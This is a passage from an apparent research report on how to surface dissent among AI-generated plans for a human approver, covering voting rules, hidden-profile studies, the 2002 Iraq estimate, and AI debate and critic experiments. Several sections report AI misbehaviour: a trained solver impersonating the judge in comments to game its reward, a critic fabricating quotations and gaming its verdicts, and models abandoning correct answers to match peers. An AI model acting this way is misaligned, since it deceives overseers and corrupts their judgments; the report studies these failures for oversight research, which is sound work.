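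The opposite effect on trust probably arises because people can use a probability of freezing to make a decision more easily than a count of drafts. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000. Salting then pays whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, so the manager of the road company can act on a 30% forecast without deciding whether the forecaster is any good. The hospital's manager can't use "11 of 16" this way because nobody has compared such counts with the results of past migrations to find out how often a plan with that much support succeeds.

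The way a spread is drawn also affects how people read it. In a 2017 study of hurricane forecast maps, Lace Padilla and colleagues found that people could mistake the width of a shaded cone, which represents uncertainty about the storm's path, for the size of the storm. Drawing the individual simulated paths gave people a better sense of the probabilities, but when judging the risk to a particular place, they could give too much weight to a single path that crossed it.

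## Minority proposals and dissent in groups

If the manager saw that her sixteen drafts split 11, 4 and 1, she would know that they differ but not why. A *minority proposal* is a candidate that differs substantively from most of the others. *Dissent* is a stated reason against the winning proposal. Either can occur without the other. The four department-by-department plans are minority proposals, but they contain no objection to copying everything overnight. An overnight plan that includes a warning about the night shift's workload contains dissent but is not a minority proposal. The lone draft has both, because it proposes a delay and gives the mismatched record formats as the reason.

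A majority vote counts proposals and ignores the reasons for them, so the proposal to delay gets one vote in sixteen however good its reason is. But its reason, that mismatched formats could make records unreadable, applies to all fifteen other drafts, including the department-by-department plans. The manager could also address the problem without a delay, for example by having one format converted before the overnight copy.

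### When a rare answer deserves attention

Most minority answers are wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three small models from different companies answered 1,754 test questions, debated for two rounds and voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Always choosing its answer would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points.

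But looking into a rare answer costs much less than adopting it, so an answer can easily be worth checking even when it isn't worth adopting. Suppose an hour of a technician's time costs the hospital $100, a month's delay costs $100,000, and a morning of unreadable records costs $200,000. If an hour's check would prevent the failure, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a mismatch is above 1 in 2,000. Delaying the move without checking is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 2.

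A rare answer also deserves attention if it rests on information the others lack. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen agents worked from a summary of the two record systems, and the other agent opened both format specifications. The fifteen drafts are no evidence against the mismatch, because none of those agents looked for it. If all sixteen agents read the specifications and fifteen found no problem, the lone draft is more likely to be mistaken. A log of the files each agent opened would distinguish these cases, but voting doesn't use that information.

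### The surprisingly popular rule

When people vote, they can also discard a correct answer that only a few of them know. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method for recovering that answer without knowing who the experts are. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

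Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, so the rule selects it.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this works with a simple model. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would vote yes. It isn't, and 67% do. People know both percentages but not which one applies, so they treat their own vote as a clue. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter is 67% confident of being right and predicts that 86% will vote yes. A no voter is 83% confident and predicts 71%. Every prediction falls between 67% and 95%, so the actual yes vote of 67% must be lower than predicted.

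They compare this with a model of a question to which "yes" is correct, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| More popular than predicted | No | Yes |

The two questions differ in the predictions but not in the votes or confidence, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

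In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues note that the rule can still fail when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading.

The rule has brought smaller gains in forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students to predict 216 American football games. The rule got 51.4% right, and a majority vote got 53.9%. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the rule did slightly better than a majority vote, with 60.2% right against 59.0%. It also did slightly better among knowledgeable basketball fans. But it did worse than a majority vote at predicting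 elections among people who merely described themselves as experts on politics.

The rule looks less promising for language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a version that infers the predictions from how often the models' answers agree across many questions. They prove that, under their assumptions, the correct answer leads by more on average in a majority vote than under this rule. In a simulation of four models choosing between two options, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the rule 79.9%. They also prove that majority voting is optimal for repeated samples from one model. Both proofs assume that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, but drafts of one plan by one model tend to share mistakes.

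More basically, the rule relies on some people knowing something others don't, and sixteen drafts written from the same files may include none with such private information. The lone objection has only one vote in sixteen, or about 6%. It would count as surprisingly popular if the average prediction were 2%, but a single vote could easily be a chance mistake.

### Facts that only one member knows

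Discussion ought to help a group decide when one member knows something important. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this with students who chose a student body president in groups of four. Candidate A was the best of three, with eight good points to four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, though the group together still had all the information. Psychologists now call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because members can find the best option only by combining what they know.

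Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with scattered information, only 18% did, even though the researchers had warned members that others might have read different things. Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact four people know has four chances to be mentioned, and that people mostly mention facts that favor the candidate they already prefer. All seven groups that chose A despite scattered information had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

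Later experiments produced the same pattern. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarizes, found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about facts only one member knew. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than fully informed groups.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but groups they had set up to split between B and C did no better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a stronger test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked people which of four candidates an airline should hire as a pilot, then used the answers to form 135 groups of three.

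| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues use "dissent" for any difference in preferences, which this report calls minority proposals. Even a wrong minority proposal helped, apparently because it kept people talking. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed.

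The hospital's manager would be reading alone, so a second plan on her screen might not have the same effect. The last row of the table is more encouraging, since giving everyone the facts worked better than any mix of opinions. If the only important fact in the lone draft is that two formats differ, she could receive just that fact.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

An organization that wants dissent can also assign someone to provide it. A *devil's advocate* criticizes the leading plan without having to believe the criticism or suggest an alternative. In *dialectical inquiry*, someone prepares a counterplan based on opposing assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis compared both techniques with an "expert" approach, in which people receive one recommendation and no criticism, much as the manager does. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, but the evidence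 for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

This is some reason to think the manager would gain more from an objection to the winning plan than from a rival plan. But as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, such techniques also structure the discussion, which may explain part of the benefit.

Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. A related experiment found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original view. These experiments measured the ideas people produced, and better ideas may not lead to correct decisions.

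An objection that a language model writes on request resembles a devil's advocate's. A model asked for a weakness will nearly always supply one, even if the plan is sound, so the existence of the objection is very weak evidence of a problem. The model raised the objection about record formats while drafting a plan, without being asked for criticism. That makes it somewhat better evidence, though a model can also invent a problem unprompted.

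### Teams of language models

A developer could have AI agents discuss their proposals before choosing one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports how teams of agents performed on 65 hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent starts with only some of the relevant facts. Across 15 models, the teams averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The agents could use shared information but had trouble sharing it. When the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts at the start, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%.

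Assigning a dissenter had mixed results. On three tasks, telling one of four agents to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A more specific procedure helped all three models tested. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and later summarized the evidence before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the objections from that of the shared facts.

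Discussion can also erase useful disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%. The majority's accuracy barely changed, rising from 91.8% to 92.4%.

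Before discussion, the majority of judges were wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed with the majority on 16 of them. After three rounds of discussion, the majority were wrong about 22, and no judge disagreed on any of them. One judge that had found a real bug reversed its verdict, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

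When Shu asked each judge to look again without showing it the others' verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as when the judges saw them, so pressure from the other judges was not the main cause of the rise. The 291 programs were easier than average, because unreadable replies removed many of the contested ones. Even so, a developer who wants to preserve dissent should record it before any discussion or second look.

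A model's original answer can leave traces after the model abandons it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to questions that depend on an intermediate fact. Some agents adopted that answer, but the original intermediate fact was still detectable in their internal activity. Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it could also make it much more likely to agree with the peers. One small model switched to their answer on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

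Correct minorities sometimes keep their answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents kept a correct minority answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one. However, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that in panels without diversity, correct minority judges gave up their answer more often than wrong ones switched to the right answer.

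Another option is to have a model read the discussion and decide whether to overrule the vote. He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. A small statistical model did better, with 39 correct and 9 wrong, using signs such as how often other agents endorsed each side's arguments. Still, it recovered only 22% of the correct minority answers, so a system relying on it would discard most of them.

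### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

US intelligence agencies formally record dissent in their National Intelligence Estimates, which give the majority's judgement and name the agencies that disagree. In October 2002 the agencies completed a classified estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, shortly before Congress voted to authorize war.

Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because it was trying to buy aluminum tubes that they believed were for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. The Department of Energy agreed with the majority's conclusion but thought the tubes, one of the main reasons for it, were probably not part of the program. It therefore dissented without offering a minority proposal. Air Force intelligence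 objected to another judgement, that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

The CIA released a public version on October 4. It said that most specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment, but "some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs." It did not name the agencies that disagreed, so the public could not know that "some" included the government's centrifuge specialists. It also left out the Air Force's objection. In a 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized both omissions, noting that in each case the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the leading experts on the subject.

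Even the classified version obscured one objection. The State Department's bureau called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the comment appeared in the section on the tubes. The committee found that this was an accident, partly due to haste.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The dissenters had been right about the tubes. But the estimate also wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and no agency recorded a dissent from that claim. Showing every dissent in full would therefore have exposed only some of the estimate's errors.

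### False balance

Showing dissent can also mislead people. If the manager sees one overnight plan beside the plan to delay, the two may look equally well supported, even though only one of the sixteen drafts favored a delay. Media critics call this *false balance*, a term often used for news reports that give one climate scientist and one skeptic equal space.

When people read an argument from each side, also showing them how many experts take each side may not be enough to convey how much the experts agree. In a 2016 study by Derek Koehler, all participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts overall and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. On issues where the experts largely agreed, they were also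 less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

Stating the consensus more explicitly may help. In 2022, Megan Imundo and David Rapp reported that reminding readers of the scientific consensus on climate change reduced the influence of a falsely balanced exchange.

For the hospital's drafts, though, a count may be the wrong way to weigh a proposal. Koehler's experts had presumably all considered the question, so the number on each side was informative. Counting agencies in 2002 would have favored the mistaken view of the tubes, because the agencies with the most relevant expertise were in the minority. The line "1 of 16 drafts recommends a delay" would be accurate, but the manager might assume that the record formats had been considered in the other fifteen and no problem found.

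If the logs showed that no other agent had compared the formats, a better line would be "One agent reported mismatched record formats. No other agent compared the formats." This gives the objection its proper weight without suggesting that a delay is as well supported as an overnight move. A similar line would not work for a vague warning that staff might resist the change, because nobody could verify the warning in time, and the manager could judge it only by its wording and the count of drafts.

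## Critics and debate as sources of dissent

The manager's most useful warning, about record formats, exists only because one draft in sixteen happened to raise it. A developer can produce dissent on purpose instead of relying on luck. The simplest way is to give the winning plan to a second model, a *critic*, and ask it to list flaws. A more elaborate way is *debate*, in which two models defend opposing answers before a judge. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person reviewing one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

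### Why a lie should be hard to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest.

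Someone defending a false answer has to defend every step of the reasoning, because an opponent can refute it by showing that one step is wrong. Suppose the claim that overnight copying is safe depends on ten smaller claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level then has 10,000 facts, far too many for the manager to check. In a debate, the opponent names the false claim among the first ten, then the false one among the ten that support it, and so on. After four choices, the two sides are arguing about a single fact, such as whether a date field puts the day or the month first, which the manager can settle by opening the two format specifications. If the opponent always knows where the fault is, the manager has to check only that one fact.

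OpenAI, where all three worked at the time, gave an everyday example. One AI recommends a vacation in Alaska and another recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The traveler can't compare every destination but can find out how long a passport takes. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of earlier attempts to break complex questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

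Irving and his co-authors also drew an analogy between debate and complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a short proof can settle the problems in a class called NP, while one who watches two perfect debaters can settle those in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger. Chess gives a rough idea of the difference. A proof that White can force a win would have to cover every possible reply by Black, and might be too long to write down. If two perfect players play a single game instead, anyone can see who won.

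The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who gets the last step right. In an early experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. People are less dependable, even on small steps. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

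### Arguments too long to refute

Debate also assumes that the honest side can find the false step. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The opponent may have good separate evidence that the conclusion is false, but a step picked at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the bad one. A judge who accepts long arguments unless somebody identifies an error will accept this one, while a judge who rejects them will also reject sound arguments of the same length.

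Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two answers. *Doubly-efficient debate*, from 2023, is designed to let an honest debater win with modest computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. In *prover-estimator debate*, from 2025, one AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to say which is false. The first AI can then dispute any of those probabilities.

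In the example, the second AI could rate every step 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the second AI has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. The first AI gains little by disputing a step, because 99.9% of the steps are right. But at 99.99% per step, the chance that all 1,000 are right rises to about 90%. The method's guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences in the probability of each step, and it is unclear how many practical arguments meet this condition.

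### The same selection with one adviser and with two

Theory can't show whether real judges side with the truth, especially when advisers are chosen for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such selection slightly lowered the accuracy of models in political conversations. An earlier experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), found that best-of-n selection of advisers had opposite effects on judges in consultancies and debates.

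The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (around 5,000 words). Only the advisers, not the judges, could read the story. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Advisers could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so a debate didn't give the judge more to read. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

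To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had them write several versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing. When the judge was also a model, choosing from more versions made consultants win more often and the judge less accurate. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judge more accurate.

For example, suppose a judge believes a consultant 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when the consultant is wrong. The judge is then correct in 90% of the first cases and 40% of the second, which averages to 65%. If selection raises the rates of belief to 95% and 80%, accuracy falls to 57.5%. In the experiment, selection did help wrong consultants more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room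 to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

In a debate both sides become more persuasive, so the result depends on the gap between them. If the side with the correct answer leads by d points on the Elo scale, it wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When the debater defending the correct answer has a 100-point lead, the judge is right 64% of the time, and with a 200-point lead, 76%. The lead grew as the debaters became more persuasive, probably because better debaters are better at finding the passage that contradicts the false answer, and an opponent can't remove a verified quotation.

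The researchers then tested people, using GPT-4-Turbo advisers whose arguments were the best of sixteen.

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results come from 21 people the researchers kept from a group of 30 after a training phase. The researchers did not test people at different levels of selection, so the evidence that selection pushes accuracy in opposite directions comes only from model judges.

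People were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. When they were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the correct side had chosen weak quotations. When they were wrong after a consultancy, it was usually because they had failed to get the important quotations from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. People were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the debate questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

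One objection is that the model judge was too easy to fool. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, the AI judge in the earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50% in this design. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and trained the debaters instead of only selecting their arguments. The judge still became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, and the improvement was statistically significant only for debate.

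The hidden story and the verified quotations matter more, because they give the debaters information the judge lacks and a way to prove what they say. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supports it. The hospital could similarly verify quotations from the two format specifications, but nobody can quote a document to prove that the night shift will cope.

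### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate has a weaker record when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others published a test of debate with model judges on reading, mathematics, programming and logic. As Carro and colleagues summarize it, debate without hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. A later replication with seven models found similar results. More persuasive debaters no longer made the judge more accurate when their advantage was better reasoning instead of extra information.

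Two experiments with people have been more favorable, though the gains were smaller than in the story experiment. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views. The advisers were versions of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had a clear advantage of 15.2 points over consultancy among people with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point advantage among skeptics could have been due to chance.

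Much of debate's advantage came from participants who started with the correct answer. Only 49.3% of participants kept their correct answer after a consultant argued against it. In debates, a second adviser defended the correct answer. Participants with mainstream views switched from the correct answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements before reading anything. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

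The low starting score makes that gain harder to interpret. Random answers to a two-choice question are right 50% of the time on average, so a group that starts at 41.3% could gain almost nine points without learning anything. The two groups' final scores also differ by only about nine points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 100 people in each group. The result supports debate, but more than 40% of people still chose the false statement after hearing someone argue for the true one.

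Combining several judges' answers helped. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterward. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

Debate did little to help weaker models judge accurately. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models Carro's team tested showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and many of these models already had the relevant facts.

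How often correct minority judges gave in depended on who else was on the panel. In panels of three copies of one model, 25.8% of correct minority judges gave up their answer during discussion, while 17.7% of mistaken ones corrected theirs. This happened even though the correct minority had been slightly more confident on average. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% of correct minority judges giving in and 27.8% of mistaken ones changing to the right answer. The researchers had instructed the models to hold the mistaken beliefs, so some may have stuck to an error for that reason.

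### When the adviser is usually right

Consultants in these experiments were wrong about half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with an AI that is usually right. Figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%, or about 79%, compared with the 70% they reached with debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. People who always believed the consultant that was right 90% of the time would do better still, at 90%.

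This is a strong argument for showing the manager a single recommendation from a reliable system. But her approval adds something only when the system is wrong, so her role isn't to raise the average. When the system is wrong, debate leads by about 70% to 37% in the same figures.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a test much closer to the overseer's situation. In it, 192 people each answered four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was usually right. Everyone guessed first and then questioned the model. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers.

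People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. Reading both sides did make people defer less to the model. On average, the odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled, compared with a rise of about fivefold among those who only questioned it. People who read both sides were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. However, the stated confidence of this group was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

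Across both groups, people gave the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In most of the rest, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by asking several questions.

In a second study, participants could research the model's answers online, some with the model's guidance. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. This fits *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A manager who has just read a persuasive overnight plan may look for reasons it will work, and she will probably find some.

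### Real flaws and false alarms

A critic has an easier task than a debater, because it can say what is wrong with a plan without proposing a better one. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

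False alarms do less harm when somebody can check them. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw, and a critic detects 60% of those flaws but also wrongly flags 30% of sound plans. Out of 1,000 plans, it correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags 270, so only 18% of its warnings are right. If a hospital technician can check each warning in an hour for $100, the hospital pays $550 for every flaw it finds, far less than the $200,000 a failure would cost. If nobody can check, refusing every flagged plan would discard 270 sound plans to stop 60 flawed ones, and the other 40 flawed plans would still get through.

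Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how a critic affects both kinds of error. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with the critic than when the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The share of correct solutions the judge rejected hardly changed. When the critic made mistakes, it more often approved a wrong solution than invented a flaw.

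In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings but not in these: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Without a critic, one of the unsuccessful judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge mostly summarized what each side had said. The manager could easily make the same mistake, since reading a confident critique can feel like having checked the plan.

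Argument after the first critique added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and one critique reached the same verdict as those who saw a full exchange 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser in favor of the solution did not help as much as debate did, so debate's benefit on those problems came from the independent check, not from the extra text. A single critique takes much less work to produce than a debate and is quicker to read. However, all of these problems had answer keys, and the researchers leave open whether a critic would help as much with a plan.

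### What training does to a critic

Developers can also use critics while training a model, which was the original purpose of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions to competition mathematics problems, as "Alice", and to criticize them, as "Bob". A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest.

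When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, she learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%.

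Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar pattern using selection without training. A weak judge picked the best of up to 20 solutions on ten programming questions. The winners convinced the judge more easily but were less often correct. Adding a critique of each solution before the judge scored it removed this effect. Also optimizing the critic made little difference, although a modest benefit could have gone undetected with so few questions.

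Bob's critiques were much less trustworthy than Alice's improvement might suggest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he received a higher reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Without a word limit, he won nearly every exchange by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, he often made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question.

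In another team's experiment, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in its final statement. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions were improving. A critic can therefore be useful for training but a bad source of warnings for the manager. The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues was more suitable because nobody had trained it to win.

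A critic may detect a flaw in a plan and still fail to persuade the person who has to decide. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned reasonably well when the task was only to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

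The same researchers tried replacing the critic with a comparison, in which the judge saw two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one. They hoped that a correct solution would expose the errors in a wrong one. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster than the one that saw a single solution, because the comparing judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. At least for a model judge, seeing a rival solution did not have the same effect as reading a stated objection.

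### Which two answers the judge hears

In the experiments on stories and COVID-19 claims, the researchers made sure that one of the two sides was right, but the hospital has no such guarantee. If one of the debaters defends the right answer in only 70% of cases, a judge who picks it 88% of the time when it is defended will choose it in about 62% of all cases.

Someone or something also has to pick the two plans, so the problem of selection returns. If the system picks two of the sixteen drafts at random, they have a 51% chance of recommending the same strategy, and the only draft that recommends delaying has a one in eight chance of being included. If the system takes one draft from each of the two most common strategies, the manager hears a debate between copying overnight and copying by department, and never hears the plan to delay. Taking the two highest-scoring drafts could easily give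 her two overnight plans. She may think she has heard both sides, without knowing that the system discarded a third before the debate began.

Debaters also have little reason to mention a problem that both plans share. If both rely on the same wrong count of patient records, pointing this out would hurt each side equally. The department-by-department side might raise the mismatched formats, arguing that trouble would appear in the first department before it reached the others, but the overnight side would have no reason to. A critic that reviews one plan has no rival plan to defend, so it can report a shared flaw if it finds one. The developer could also give the critic all sixteen drafts, which would let it pass on the lone draft's objection without having to rediscover the mismatch.

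## One recommendation or several

A critic that had read all sixteen drafts could warn the manager about the record formats, but she would still have only one plan to approve or refuse. The system could instead give her two or three plans to choose from, or all sixteen. Comparing plans might help her notice what a single plan leaves out, or it might just give her more to read.

Engineers have distinguished between these designs for decades. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on undersea robots at MIT, described ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer acting without consulting anyone. In a 2000 version by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, the computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it also carries out its suggestion if the person approves.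 The hospital's system is at level 4 or 5, depending on who runs the migration, and showing three of the sixteen plans would move it down to level 3. The scale measures how much of the choice people keep, but not how well they choose.

### When the computer goes first

In 1994 Layton, Smith and McCoy reported an experiment in which 30 airline pilots replanned flights that had run into problems such as bad weather. With one version of the planning tool, pilots sketched their own routes. With another, they could also set constraints and ask the computer for a route that met them. A more automated version proposed a route without being asked. Such tools work from an incomplete model of the world, so pilots are supposed to catch bad suggestions.

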